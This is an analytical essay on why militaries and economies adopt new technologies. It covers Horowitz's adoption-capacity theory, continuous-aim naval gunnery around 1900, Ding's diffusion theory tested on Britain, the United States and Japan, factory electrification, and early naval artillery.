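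This variable records when a group began rather than how resistant to change it had become. Gilli and Gilli (2015), in *Authors' Response*, add that 18 of the 41 groups that adopted suicide bombing formed after the 11 September 2001 attacks. The tactic was well known by then, and some groups may have formed intending to use it. Such a group would look flexible in the data even if it never had to change.

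In the reply that Gilli and Gilli quote, Horowitz argued that adoption depends on whether a group was founded before or after an innovation's debut. His core prediction is that groups founded before 1981 should be less likely to adopt suicide bombing than later ones. He also ran new tests, including one that accounted for a group's last active year and excluded groups that had disappeared before 1987. Gilli and Gilli welcomed the new tests but replied that the tests still could not distinguish flexible groups from groups created for the purpose.

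The two sides also disagreed about whether to measure a group's size. Gilli and Gilli preferred to do so because Clayton Christensen, whose term "disruptive innovation" Horowitz uses, had found that large firms struggle with such innovations and had given examples of old firms that coped and young ones that failed. Horowitz replied that size was the wrong test and that he drew on a wider body of management research, including Rebecca Henderson's work on makers of chip-making equipment. Gilli and Gilli answered that Henderson also treats size as important, and that a footnote in Horowitz's own article had suggested testing it if the data existed.

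Gilli and Gilli's last objection is that Horowitz treats every group as equally interested in the tactic, so a group that did not want to use it looks like one that could not carry it out. They argue that groups turn to suicide bombing when ordinary attacks are unlikely to succeed, which they measured roughly by the number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers in the opposing army. Once they included this measure, Horowitz's age variable lost significance at the 5 per cent level in seven of nine models. Horowitz objected that most suicide attacks hit fixed targets such as bases and police stations, which a count of armoured vehicles hardly describes. Gilli and Gilli conceded that the measure was imperfect.

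Horowitz's reply supports a narrower claim than his theory needs. Organisations founded after an innovation may well adopt it more often than older ones, but not necessarily because older ones are rigid. A bookshop founded in 1999 was more likely to sell online than one founded in 1959, partly because its owners could plan for online sales from the start. Gilli and Gilli's criticism shows that age is a poor measure of organisation. They don't dismiss organisation in general, and elsewhere argue that it has held back the spread of drones.

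### Better shooting with the same guns

A change in naval gunnery around 1900 shows the role of organisation more clearly, because the navies involved already had the guns. The historian Elting Morison (1950) described in *A Case Study of Innovation* how the US Navy first rejected and then adopted continuous-aim firing, a way of keeping a gun on its target while the ship rolled.

Until 1898, a gunner estimated the range, raised the barrel to the matching angle, and waited for the ship's roll to bring his sights onto the target. Because he took a moment to react, he had to decide to fire slightly before the sights were on, and each man learned how early by long practice. Some guns had telescopic sights, but gunners rarely used them to fire because the sights recoiled with the barrel and could hit them in the eye.

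That year Percy Scott, the captain of the British cruiser HMS *Scylla*, watched his crews shoot badly in rough weather. One man did better than the rest, and Scott saw that he was turning his elevating wheel back and forth to offset the ship's roll, apparently without realising it. Scott changed the gearing on all his guns so any gunner could do this quickly, and mounted the telescopes so they no longer moved with the recoil. He also rigged a small moving target near each muzzle, so men could practise every day with a rifle fixed inside the gun. Within a year *Scylla* was setting gunnery records.

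William Sims, a junior American officer, met Scott on the China Station in 1900 and tried the method on his own ship. Over two years he sent 13 reports to Washington. Officials filed the early ones without replying. Sims then made his language deliberately offensive and sent copies to other officers, which finally drew a response.

The Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the guns, replied that American equipment was about as good as British equipment, so any fault lay with the men and the officers who trained them. It also said continuous aim was impossible. In its experiments, five men working the elevating gear of a six-inch gun could not move the gun fast enough to offset a roll of five degrees in ten seconds.

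The bureau had carried out those experiments on dry land, at the Washington Navy Yard, where the men had to set a heavy, stationary gun moving and then stop it. As a ship moves at sea, the gun's inertia tends to keep it pointing the same way, so the crew has much less work to do. Morison notes that some American ships were already using continuous aim when the bureau declared it mathematically impossible. The result was correct for a gun on land, and the people who ran the experiments had designed the gear that Sims was criticising.

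The rest of the story comes from Morison's longer 1966 version, *Gunfire at Sea*, which the forum user miletus12 (2022) reproduced in *The Spanish American War, Lessons Learned the Hard Way*. Sims, still a lieutenant, wrote directly to President Theodore Roosevelt. Roosevelt brought him home late in 1902 and made him Inspector of Target Practice, a post he held for six years. By 1905 continuous aim was standard practice in the US Navy, according to the University of Houston's radio series The Engines of Our Ingenuity.

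### How much the shooting improved

Morison reports that in 1899 five American ships each fired for five minutes at an old lightship 1,600 yards away and made two hits in total, both on the sails. Six years later one gunner hit a target 75 feet by 25 feet 15 times in a minute at the same range, and half his shots landed in a square 50 inches across. Morison puts the overall improvement in accuracy at about 3,000 per cent in six years.

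These numbers don't measure the same thing. Two hits in 25 minutes of firing is 0.08 a minute, so 15 a minute is almost 190 times as many, whereas a rise of 3,000 per cent is a factor of 31. The first comparison is between whole ships and one gunner, presumably an outstanding one, firing at a different target. The second comes from an unnamed "student", according to the 1966 version. Morison was Sims's biographer and son-in-law. The navy's shooting clearly improved a great deal, but exactly how much is uncertain.

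Naval officers at the time disagreed about what had improved gunnery. *Who are those thin men, papa, with old clothes on?* (1909), published in the US Naval Institute's journal, criticised a writer for giving all the credit to British training under Scott, and stressed the telescopic sight instead. An American officer, Bradley Fiske, had fitted such a sight to a ship in 1892 and had sketched the idea of continuous aim, but his captain judged the sight useless. Sims was also not the only American calling for better training. Before Sims returned, *Some Thoughts Our Ordnance Material* (1902) argued that the navy should teach men to use good guns properly rather than put up with imperfect ones.

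Continuous aim also solved only part of the problem, because a gunner who holds his sights perfectly steady will still miss if he has set them for the wrong distance. *Training Ranges and Long Range Firing* (1904) argued that officers who wanted gunners to judge distance, wind and the enemy's speed as well misunderstood how to teach accurate aiming. *Fire Control* (1904) assumed well-trained gunners and dealt with how a ship could give them the right range. Later historians of naval gunnery, such as Jon Sumida and Norman Friedman, have closely studied that second task, which became harder as ranges grew. At Jutland in 1916, the British and German fleets hit with only about 3 per cent of their heavy shells, at many times the range of the 1899 practice.

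The case still supports Horowitz's general point. The new gears and sights cost little compared with a ship, yet the navy resisted them until the president intervened. But Sims reported that most American guns needed modification before their crews could use the method, so the bureau could not have solved the problem with training alone.

The main change in the US Navy between 1901 and 1905 was that Roosevelt put a supporter of the method in charge of target practice, which took the decision away from the officials whose equipment Sims had criticised. The navy's age does little to explain what happened, because it had barely changed. Weak competition contributed to the delay. The navy had just beaten Spain, and although only 121 of its 9,500 shots had hit, by Morison's count, officers could reasonably feel that their gunnery was good enough. Organisation and complacency together delayed adoption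 until about seven years after Scott's first trials. That delay could have been disastrous in a war, but it is short compared with the decades that many technologies take to reach a country.

### When the technology is broader than a weapon

Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, object that theories of military innovation rest largely on technologies with fairly narrow uses, such as gunsights and battleships, and neglect steam, electricity and computing, which may have changed war more. They call the military effect of a general-purpose technology a general-purpose military transformation and expect it to have several features. The technology improves many military activities rather than producing one decisive weapon. It raises the productivity of the factories that supply the armed forces. Most of its effect arrives late because it needs new skills and further inventions.

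They also predict who will benefit. An armed force with the right culture and budget may adopt one electrical device, but to use electricity throughout its work it needs engineers, suppliers and power systems from the civilian economy. Most of the development happens there because civilian uses vastly outnumber military ones.

Ding and Dafoe therefore disagree with Horowitz about whether general-purpose technologies narrow the gap between strong and weak armed forces. In Horowitz's theory, a large civilian market lowers the cost of adoption, and he has argued that commercially driven AI could therefore spread quickly among armed forces. Ding and Dafoe reply that buying one dynamo doesn't count as adopting electricity. If the leading military powers also have the strongest civilian industries, the technology may reinforce their lead.

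Electricity's important military uses were searchlights, electric firing of guns, telephones and wireless telegraphy, rather than the army-destroying rays that popular writers imagined in the late nineteenth century. Electrical instruments also helped to direct the long-range guns of dreadnoughts. Even the leaders adopted these technologies slowly. The US Navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took 15 more years to integrate it fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. The navy also resisted Sims in those years. Horowitz's organisational barriers therefore matter for general-purpose technologies too, though they are only part of the difficulty.

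Armed forces also had to compete with civilian employers for skilled workers. Before the First World War, an electrician-sergeant in the US Army earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100. The army used direct current in its coastal forts while commercial suppliers were moving to alternating current. It eventually gave up its own standard because separate power systems cost too much.

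The main test compares Britain with Russia. Britain produced far more electricity per person and could draw on civilian engineers for its wartime signals intelligence. Russia's armed forces tried hard to make up for a weak industry by funding research, training scientists and subsidising firms, and their electric mines were good enough that Japan sent a delegation to study them in 1877. But Russian industry depended on foreign suppliers for transformers and measuring instruments, and could not replace these imports when war cut them off. At Tannenberg in 1914, Russian troops lacked signalling equipment and people who could encrypt messages, so the Germans learned their marching orders. Russia lost the battle, and the Germans took about 100,000 prisoners.

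Ding and Dafoe test whether general poverty or a backward officer corps could explain Russia's lag by looking at submarines, which appeared in the same period but had few civilian uses. If poverty or culture explained all of it, Russia should have lagged just as badly in submarines. Instead, it launched the first submarine minelayer in 1912, and some of its boats matched the best foreign designs. In the Baltic, British submarines sank 15 merchant ships, and Russia's *Bars* class sank eight in 1916 and 1917.

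The submarine comparison is ingenious but not very precise. Sinkings and electricity output per person have no common scale, so nobody can say exactly how much smaller the submarine gap was. Britain also sent only a small flotilla to the Baltic, where Russia was fighting from its own ports. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge the limits of a single case. It is still hard to blame Russia's failure on its armed forces alone, since they managed well with mines and submarines, which needed only small groups of specialists.

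It also exposes a gap in adoption-capacity theory. Horowitz's indicators describe the armed force and, as the Yale Review of International Studies points out, leave out the education of the workforce. This omission may not matter much for a battleship or a gunsight, because a navy can train the few thousand people it needs. But it mattered a great deal for electricity, since a rich and flexible army could meet both of Horowitz's conditions and still lack the electricians to wire its forts.

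Ding and Dafoe expect AI to follow a similar course in armed forces, with larger effects on communications, intelligence, decision support and logistics than on weapons. They also think that people who forecast a military transformation within ten to twenty years confuse fast progress in a technology with fast adoption. They acknowledge that the analogy has limits, and that some AI systems can act on their own, which electrical equipment could not. An AI system that could do the electrician-sergeant's job would ease the shortage on which much of their argument depends.

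## The view that wide diffusion decides, and its rival, early dominance

Russia's army lacked electricians in 1914, and only a larger civilian electrical industry could have supplied them. Leading-sector theorists think a country builds an economy that can supply such workers by dominating new industries early, while Ding thinks it does so by spreading a general-purpose technology through old and unglamorous industries as well.

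### Early dominance

Leading-sector theory, the older of the two views, comes mainly from the political scientists Robert Gilpin, George Modelski and William Thompson. Modelski and Thompson traced waves of new industries back to tenth-century Song China and linked them to the periods when successive countries led the world. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who attributes hegemony to a "near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors".

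In the early-dominance theory, firms in one country are the first to make something new, or to make something old far more cheaply. For some years they have no serious competitors, so they can charge well above cost and sell all over the world. Their profits pay for more research and factories, and the taxes on those profits pay for a navy. Suppliers and skilled workers gather near the firms, which makes it harder for latecomers in other countries to catch up.

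Gilpin based his account of how the advantage ends on the economist Raymond Vernon's product cycle. A firm first makes a new product at home, close to the engineers and customers who are still changing it. Once the design settles, production takes less skill and factories abroad can make the product for less. The original firms lose their extra profits, and their country must find another new industry or fall behind. A government that accepts this theory will pay for advanced research, train a scientific elite, support firms in promising industries and try to stop their secrets from leaking abroad.

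The early-dominance theory explains well why one country gains on others, because a monopoly by definition excludes them. If every country received a technology at the same moment and used it equally well, all would grow richer and none would pull ahead. Britain also provides good evidence for the first step of the theory, since cotton goods made up about half of all its exports by 1830.

### Wide diffusion

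Ding thinks that a few industries are usually too small to decide which country leads. The arithmetic is simple. A country's productivity growth *g* is roughly the sum of growth in each industry, weighted by the industry's share of output:

$$g=\sum_i w_i\,g_i$$

If an impressive new industry makes up 5 per cent of output and its productivity rises 6 per cent a year, it adds 0.3 percentage points to national growth. A less impressive technology that raises productivity by one point a year in industries making up 60 per cent of output adds 0.6 points. This calculation excludes monopoly profits from abroad, which leading-sector theorists would want to include, but competition from rivals eventually removes those profits.

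The second technology has its effect more slowly because each industry must work out how to use it. Ding argues that this work depends more on large numbers of ordinary engineers than on a few outstanding scientists. He uses the term "skill infrastructure" for the education, training and professional bodies that spread engineering skills in a country. This infrastructure has changed from night lectures for mechanics in the early nineteenth century to computer science degrees in the late twentieth.

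The two theories therefore make different predictions about the same events.

| | Early dominance | Wide diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Large gains soon after the breakthrough | Small gains at first, large ones after decades |
| Phase of advantage | Invention and early production | Adoption across the economy |
| Breadth of growth | A few new industries and their suppliers | Many industries, old and new |
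| Institutions required | Advanced research, elite training, support for chosen industries | Broad engineering education, shared standards, links between colleges and ordinary firms |

In an interview with the think tank ECIPE (2025), Ding said his book does not fully explain why Britain became a great power. In it, he asks how technology made Britain the most productive economy, if technology drove the country's rise. His evidence could therefore favour diffusion over early dominance without showing that either mattered more than, say, coal or overseas trade.

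### Why factory electricity paid so late

Ding's prediction about timing relies on a pattern that the economic historian Paul David made famous. In the 1980s, economists were puzzled that productivity grew slowly even though American firms were buying computers in great numbers. David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, replied that productivity had also grown slowly as electricity spread. A longer version, *Computer and Dynamo*, calls the two machines "general purpose engines", around which a whole economy has to reorganise.

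Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, explains what had to change inside the factory. In the 1880s one steam engine or water wheel usually drove all the machines. It turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in parallel rows. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. A breakdown could stop a whole room or the entire plant.

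American factories probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883, and the motor initially just replaced the engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts and belts. By then some firms had started using group drive, in which each set of machines had its own motor and short shaft. This allowed one department to run while the rest of the plant was idle, and architects could put workshops in separate wings.

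The last step was unit drive, in which each machine had its own motor. Engineers argued about it from the mid-1890s, and most observers in 1904 expected it to prevail for large tools. It became the most common method only after the First World War.

Many owners bought their first motors to save coal. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent, but energy made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of a product's cost, so this saved less than 1 per cent of the total. Unit drive brought much larger gains because it let managers rearrange the work. They could place machines in the order of production and run cranes overhead where belts had been. The roofs of new buildings no longer had to carry shafting, so they could be lighter, and some had skylights.

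Manufacturers reported to engineering societies that output rose by 20 or 30 per cent, or more, with the same floor space, machines and workers. These speakers were enthusiasts, and some sold electrical equipment. Even a quarter of the gain they reported would have been worth several times the coal saving.

Devine's national figures show the delay. The productivity columns are indexes for American manufacturing in which 1879 equals 100.

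| Year | Electric motors' share of power for machinery | Output per hour of labour | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1909 and 1919, electric motors' share of factory power more than doubled, but output per hour rose only 12 per cent. Over the next ten years, their share rose by half and output per hour rose by 72 per cent. After falling for four decades, output per unit of capital recovered by half in the next.

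Electricity was not the only cause of the productivity growth of the 1920s. Assembly lines were spreading in the same years, and Congress sharply restricted immigration, which gave employers more reason to save labour. Nobody collected national figures on how many factories used unit drive, so Devine infers its timing from engineers' debates, the design of machine tools and the growth of power companies. But the order of events fits David's argument well, and the assembly line would have been hard to lay out under a ceiling full of shafts.

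David blamed the delay mainly on old factories that still worked. Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes him as saying that it was unprofitable to replace "still serviceable manufacturing plants" built for water and steam. Devine adds that machine makers were slow to design tools for individual motors and that cheap electricity came late. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 per cent of their products for such motors. In 1909 factories generated their own power for 64 per cent of their motor capacity, but by 1919 they bought the power for 57 per cent of it from utilities, which could also supply firms too small to own a generator.

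Some economists doubt that electricity is a useful guide to computers, because they think the two technologies spread in quite different ways. A later paper, *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*, defends the comparison. Devine's account of steam gives a reason for some caution about generalising to all general-purpose technologies. When factories moved from water power to steam before 1870, they changed the source of power but kept much the same shafts, belts and layout. A long delay is therefore likely only where the main benefit comes from reorganising the work.

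### When a firm should adopt

The delay makes sense once the cost of co-invention is counted. A firm should adopt a technology when the benefit exceeds the price plus the cost of the changes it must make:

$$b_i>p+c_i$$

Here *b*ᵢ is the present value of what firm *i* will gain, *p* is the price of the equipment and *c*ᵢ is the firm's cost of co-invention.

Two hypothetical machine shops would each gain $100,000 from unit drive and pay $40,000 for motors and wiring. One is about to put up a new building and can plan it around the motors, so its co-invention cost is $30,000. Its total cost is $70,000, which leaves it $30,000 ahead. The other has a sound building full of shafts. It would have to strip them out, move its machines, retrain its workers and lose several weeks of output, for a co-invention cost of $80,000. Its total cost would be $120,000, so it is right to wait.

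Halving the price of the motors would only let the second shop break even. An engineer who had done the job before and could cut the shop's co-invention cost by $30,000 would make adoption worthwhile at the original price. This is roughly why Ding emphasizes engineers so much. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company announced that it would lend motors to manufacturers and do the engineering and installation free, which lowered both costs.

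Benefits also differ between firms, and Agrawal and colleagues think economists have paid too little attention to this. They reinterpret a study of 86,879 American business establishments in 2000. Complicated internal software was more common in large cities, as expected if co-invention costs less there. But e-mail and web browsing, which needed little expertise, were somewhat more common in smaller places, where cheap communication with the outside world was worth more.

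The rule leaves out timing. A firm that would profit from adopting today may profit more by waiting a year for a lower price, or by waiting until its old equipment wears out. Fast-growing industries build more new plants, so they tend to adopt first even if their engineers are no better than anyone else's. American manufacturers increased their capital by 86 per cent between 1899 and 1909, by the index Devine uses, so many of them were in the position of the first machine shop.

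### Britain, 1780–1840

Ding tests the two theories on three industrial revolutions. In the first, cotton was the obvious leading sector. *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of Ding's book (Wellisz, 2024), reports that cotton output soared after the invention of the spinning jenny and the water frame. But textiles accounted for only a small part of the later growth in productivity, industrial production and income per person. Ding attributes Britain's lead to the spread of machinery and the factory system across many trades.

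The timing of Britain's industrial lead fits the view that wide diffusion decides. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated industrial output per person on a scale where Britain in 1900 equals 100. Britain rose from 16 in 1800 to 25 in 1830 and 64 in 1860, while France rose from 9 to 12 and then 20. Britain's lead therefore grew most after 1830, half a century after the great cotton inventions. British furnaces made about 70,000 tons of pig iron in 1788 and about 1.4 million in 1840, and much of the increase went into machines, engines and rails.

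Economic historians have long disputed whether Britain's growth was broad. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley argued that fast technical progress was confined to a few industries, chiefly cotton and iron, while most of the economy changed slowly. Peter Temin tested this in 1997 with trade figures. He reasoned that if Britain had improved only in cotton and iron, it should have imported many other manufactures. Instead it exported hardware, haberdashery and much else. Harley and Crafts replied that a country with a growing population and limited farmland had to export a wide range of goods to pay for food, even if it made most of them in the old way. Ding's argument requires something close to Temin's view to be right.

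### The United States, Britain and Germany, 1870–1914

Angus Maddison's estimates put American income per person at about 77 per cent of the British level in 1870 and 108 per cent in 1913. Germany rose from 58 to 74 per cent over the same period. Ding attributes the American rise to interchangeable manufacture, in which machine tools cut metal parts so exactly that workers could assemble them with little filing by hand. These methods began in gun-making and spread to sewing machines, bicycles and many other products. Electricity came too late to explain much of the American rise, because American factories got most of their gains from it after 1919.

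The German dye industry is Ding's best evidence against the view that early dominance decides. By 1913 German companies made well over four-fifths of the world's synthetic dyes, and they had the research laboratories and university chemists that leading-sector theorists recommend. Yet Germany's income per person was about a quarter below Britain's.

American dye makers were weak, but American engineers learned to treat chemical production as a series of standard operations, such as distilling, filtering and drying, that they could use in almost any plant. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology began teaching chemical engineering as a separate course in 1888. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen review Ding's book in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a round table that includes his reply. They take its lesson to be that the United States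 gained the lasting advantage by spreading basic chemical processes through many industries.

The timing of chemical engineering's spread weakens it as evidence for Ding's view. The chemist Arthur D. Little named "unit operations" only in 1915, and the approach spread mostly after the First World War. It may help explain how the United States stayed ahead, but it can't explain how the country overtook Britain before 1914. A defender of leading sectors could also fairly point out that Germany gained a good deal on Britain in this period. Germany's dominance in dyes also gave it a kind of power that productivity figures don't measure, since Britain lost the supplier of most of its dyes when war broke out in 1914.

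A larger problem for Ding is that the United States seems to have overtaken Britain largely outside manufacturing, even if machine tools explain why its factories were so far ahead to begin with. Stephen Broadberry's comparisons suggest that American factory workers produced about twice as much as British ones both around 1870 and on the eve of the war. The United States caught up overall mainly because people left farming for more productive work and because services improved. Ding could reply that services also adopted new methods, such as the telegraph and the typewriter, but those technologies are not central to his case.

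### Japan and the United States, 1960–2000

Leading-sector theory made a prediction about Japan that failed. Ding finds that Japan's leading sectors grew faster than America's from 1960 to 1990. By the late 1980s, Japanese firms made about half of the world's semiconductors and dominated consumer electronics, and many American writers expected Japan to become the economic leader. But Japan's productivity stopped catching up with America's in the 1990s. Ding attributes this to wider use of computers by American firms, particularly in services. His data show that the gap in computer use between the two countries widened during that decade.

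Defenders of the older theory can argue that Japan had won the wrong sectors. It led in memory chips and televisions, while two American companies, Microsoft and Intel, controlled the operating system and the microprocessor in most personal computers and earned enormous profits from them. Ding's thesis considers this argument, known as "Wintelism". The argument has some force, but if theorists can only tell which sectors were leading after one country has won, the theory is little help to a government choosing sectors in advance.

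In the round table, David Kang offers a simpler explanation: Japan had too few people. He puts Japan's population in the 1990s at about a third of America's, though Ding's figure of about half is more accurate. On Ding's figure, Japan would have needed about twice America's income per person to match the size of the American economy. Kang thinks nobody seriously expected that, regardless of what happened with computers.

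Ding answers that his theory concerns productivity, and that Japan's challenge was real. In the early 1990s Japan's GDP per person peaked at about 85 per cent of the American level, and its total GDP reached 71 per cent. These two figures can't rest on the same prices, because with half of America's population and 85 per cent of its income per person, Japan would have had an economy about 43 per cent as large. The higher total probably uses market exchange rates from when the yen was very strong. Kang is right that, on a consistent measure, Japan was far from matching the American economy.

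But population can't explain why Japan's productivity stopped catching up with America's, because Japan had about half as many people as the United States both when it was closing the gap in the 1970s and when it stopped. Ding's question is the better one here, and Kang's other explanation matters more than population. Kang argues that Japan's leaders avoided economic reforms and its society grew comfortable, so the economy grew by only 0.97 per cent a year between 1990 and 2019.

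Japan's slow growth may have caused some of the gap in computer use that Ding treats as a cause of the slow growth. Share and land prices collapsed after 1989 and left the country's banks with huge bad loans. Firms that can't borrow, or that expect no growth, are unlikely to spend heavily on computers.

### Whether skills came first

The same question about cause and effect applies to engineers. Ding argues that a country with a broad base of engineering skills spreads a technology faster. But young people also study a subject because employers are hiring, and colleges open departments where students want them.

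Training usually began after a technology had appeared but before its use was widespread. The London Mechanics' Institute opened in 1823, some 40 years after the start of the period in which Ding says mechanisation gave Britain its lead. In the United States, Congress granted land for colleges of agriculture and "the mechanic arts" in 1862, well before the country overtook Britain. Purdue University opened the first American computer science department in 1962, about a decade after businesses began buying computers and three decades before the productivity boom of the 1990s. This timing is what one would expect if skills caused diffusion, but also if demand for the technology caused both the training and the diffusion.

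In the round table, Ding proposes that decentralised systems of science and education may do better because they respond faster when a new technology changes which skills employers want. This suggests that demand is part of why countries differ. If Ding is right, diffusion and skills reinforce each other. When a few firms adopt the technology, engineers' wages rise, more people train, and co-invention becomes easier for the next firms. A country's advantage would then depend more on how quickly its colleges respond than on how many engineers it had at the start.

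Ding tests the link between skills and adoption statistically, comparing software-engineering skill infrastructure with the spread of computers across a broader group of countries than the great powers in his case studies. Wei and Solingen think the test helps to show whether the theory applies more generally, and Drezner counts the book's quantitative evidence in its favour. The test is useful because three cases aren't enough to separate the effect of skills from that of other differences between the United States and Japan. But it covers only one technology and only the step from skills to adoption, so it can't show that wider adoption makes a country an economic leader.

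A correlation between engineers and computers could also arise because either one leads to the other, or because rich countries tend to have more of both. Stronger evidence would come from a change in training unrelated to local demand. The American act of 1862 is a promising candidate, since it gave each state 30,000 acres per member of Congress, regardless of how many engineers its industries needed. In Dranove's study, hospitals gained more from electronic records where health-IT workers were plentiful, which also suggests that skills have an effect of their own, at least on whether adoption pays.

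### Market size, resources and other causes

Three cases are few for a theory about two centuries of history. Someone predicting each result by coin toss would get all three right one time in eight. However, Ding included Japan, where the expected change of leader never came, and Wei and Solingen rightly praise him for it. The theory would be much easier to confirm if it were tested only on countries that rose.

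His thesis also examines two rival political explanations. The first is that foreign threats push governments to support new technology. This fits 1870 to 1914 poorly, because the United States faced far less danger from its neighbours than Germany did, yet became more productive. The second, known as varieties of capitalism, is that countries with freely competing markets are better at radical innovation, while countries with close ties among firms, banks and unions are better at gradual improvement. This might distinguish the United States from Japan or Germany, but scholars in this tradition group Britain with the United States, so it can't easily explain why the United States overtook Britain.

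Market size is harder to dismiss. By 1913 the United States had about 97 million people, more than twice as many as Britain, and they bought from one another without tariffs. A machine tool that makes identical parts pays for itself sooner when a firm can sell thousands of identical products. In the adoption rule, a larger market raises *b*ᵢ because the firm can spread the cost of a single redesign over more sales. American firms might therefore have adopted such tools first even with the same engineers as British firms.

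Natural resources also mattered. In 1990 the economic historian Gavin Wright found that American manufactured exports relied heavily on non-renewable resources such as minerals, and that this reliance grew between 1880 and 1920. Cheap ore, coal and oil would have favoured American industry whatever its schools were like. The same objection applies to Britain, where Robert Allen, also an economic historian, has argued that cheap coal and high wages made it profitable to replace workers with machines that would have lost money elsewhere.

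These advantages are useful only with people who can use them. In 1900, Russia and China had large populations and plenty of minerals but comparatively little modern industry. Size and resources probably gave firms more reason to adopt, and skills made adoption cheaper. Ding's cases can't show how much each contributed, because the United States had all three.

### Choosing the technology before the result is known

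Drezner finds Ding's argument persuasive about the past but of little use for the future, because governments can prepare for a general-purpose technology only if they can recognise it in advance. Ding answers that researchers have begun using measurements to identify such technologies. Sergio Petralia, for example, looks for patents that use a technology's vocabulary and counts how many technical fields they cover. Such a count could identify a technology that inventors are applying widely, although a patent doesn't show that firms use the invention or profit from it.

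Even in the historical cases, identifying the general-purpose technology required some judgement. In Ding's thesis, iron is the technology behind Britain's rise. Wellisz and Drezner, reviewing the later book, describe the British case in terms of mechanisation and the factory system. The accounts overlap, since the new machines were increasingly made of iron, but a scholar who chooses the technology after seeing the outcome has some freedom to choose the one that fits.

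Measuring diffusion also takes judgement. In the same round table, the historian Victor Seow asks what counts as successful use and who decides. The motors at the Taftville mill, for example, added to the national total for electric power even though they drove the looms through the old shafts and belts. Anyone who judged American progress by that total in 1919 would have thought electrification half complete, just before most of the gains arrived. A count of computers or software licences could mislead in the same way.

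Drezner also objects that the theory leaves out politics. The benefits may take decades to appear, longer than most politicians can wait, and new technology creates losers who may resist it. Wei and Solingen want to know which arrangements produce good skill infrastructure, and they want those arrangements identified beforehand rather than deduced from success. Ding concedes that he does not specify them. He thinks the politics are hard because broad training helps many people a little, while support for a chosen industry helps a few firms a great deal, which gives those firms a strong incentive to lobby for it.

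He is less sympathetic to the complaint that politicians can't plan so far ahead. He cites the training programmes in the American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 as long-term investment, provided the government carries them out in full. He also thinks his theory can at least tell governments what to avoid. He argues that American leaders worry too much about advanced AI leaking to China, when the United States is well placed to lead in using it. He adds that they would harm their own country by turning away Chinese students who add to the supply of AI engineers.

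## Heavy guns at sea, 1400–1650: who adopted them and why

Naval guns are not a general-purpose technology. They kept improving, and gun-making contributed to at least one other technology, since John Wilkinson's cannon-boring machine later made accurate cylinders for James Watt's steam engines. But naval guns were used to fight ships and bombard coasts, a narrow range of uses compared with electricity's. So the case can't show how a technology spreads through an economy or test Ding's claims about engineers.

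This case is better suited to explaining why some actors take up a technology while others who know about it do not. Between 1400 and 1650, republics, kingdoms, empires and trading companies all knew about guns, and many faced the same guns in battle, but they differed in their taxes, shipyards, enemies and coasts. Neither technology and competition nor institutions alone explains well who adopted heavy guns at sea. If technology and competition decided it, these actors should have converged on the best gunned ship soon after seeing it. If institutions did, the rigid and the poor should have lagged whatever their circumstances. Venice had one of Europe's oldest permanent war fleets but did not build a large broadside warship of the new kind until 1667. Chinese founders copied Portuguese guns within two years of first facing them in battle, yet more than a century later Chinese warships still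 carried only light guns.

### From small guns to the broadside

Ships carried guns for more than a century before guns changed naval combat. Sicking (2010), in *Naval warfare in Europe, c. 1330-c. 1680*, dates the first explicit evidence of a gunpowder weapon aboard a European ship to 1337 and finds that such weapons were common by 1450. East Asia was at a similar stage. The inscription on a surviving Chinese bronze gun of 1372 assigns it to a naval guard, and in 1380 a Korean fleet used gunpowder weapons to burn a large force of Japanese pirate ships. Early ship guns mostly killed people or started fires. Boarding still decided many battles in Europe, which favored tall ships, whose crews could shoot down at the enemy.

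The first vessels to benefit from heavy guns were galleys, the long, low warships that relied on oars in battle. By the early sixteenth century, the major galley fleets had mounted one large gun in the bow of each galley. The best guns were bronze and fired iron balls of 30 to 50 pounds or more, heavy enough to smash a hull. The gun slid backwards on its carriage to protect the galley from the recoil. Oars let the crew turn and aim in any wind, and a galley's low hull was hard to hit. A sailing ship was a much easier target and could fire only small arms forward. In 1513 French galleys off Brest shot their way through an English fleet and sank one of its ships. England, Sweden and Denmark built oared warships over the next half-century.

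Heavy guns mounted high on a sailing ship made it unstable. The gunport, an opening in the hull with a watertight lid, let shipwrights mount the guns lower. In *The Evolution of Naval Armament*, Robertson (1921) repeats the traditional story that Descharges invented the gunport at Brest in 1501, but Sicking reports evidence of gunports from the late fifteenth century. Builders seem to have put their largest guns at the stern first and only gradually developed the broadside, the row of guns along each side.

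Low gunports could be dangerous. Philip of Cleves, who wrote a treatise on war around 1516, warned that crews could open them only when the weather allowed. In 1545 Henry VIII's *Mary Rose*, overloaded with men and guns, heeled over in the wind and sank when water poured through her lowest ports. Kings also built huge ships for prestige, some of them nearly useless. The French *Grande Françoise*, launched in 1521, had a chapel, a tennis court and a windmill, but sat so deep in the water that she could not leave harbour.

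Guns then became cheaper. Copper made bronze guns expensive, but in the 1540s founders in south-east England succeeded in casting guns from iron. Iron guns were heavier, and the early ones had a reputation for overheating and bursting, but they cost only a third or a quarter as much as bronze ones. By the 1670s an English iron gun cost an eighth as much. *Contractor states and globalization of the market for naval artillery technology (1500–1750)* (Cossart, 2024) traces the industry's growth from one founder making iron guns in the district in 1546 to about ten masters running 19 blast furnaces there by the 1570s. English output reached 500 tonnes in 1575 and about twice that by the end of the century.

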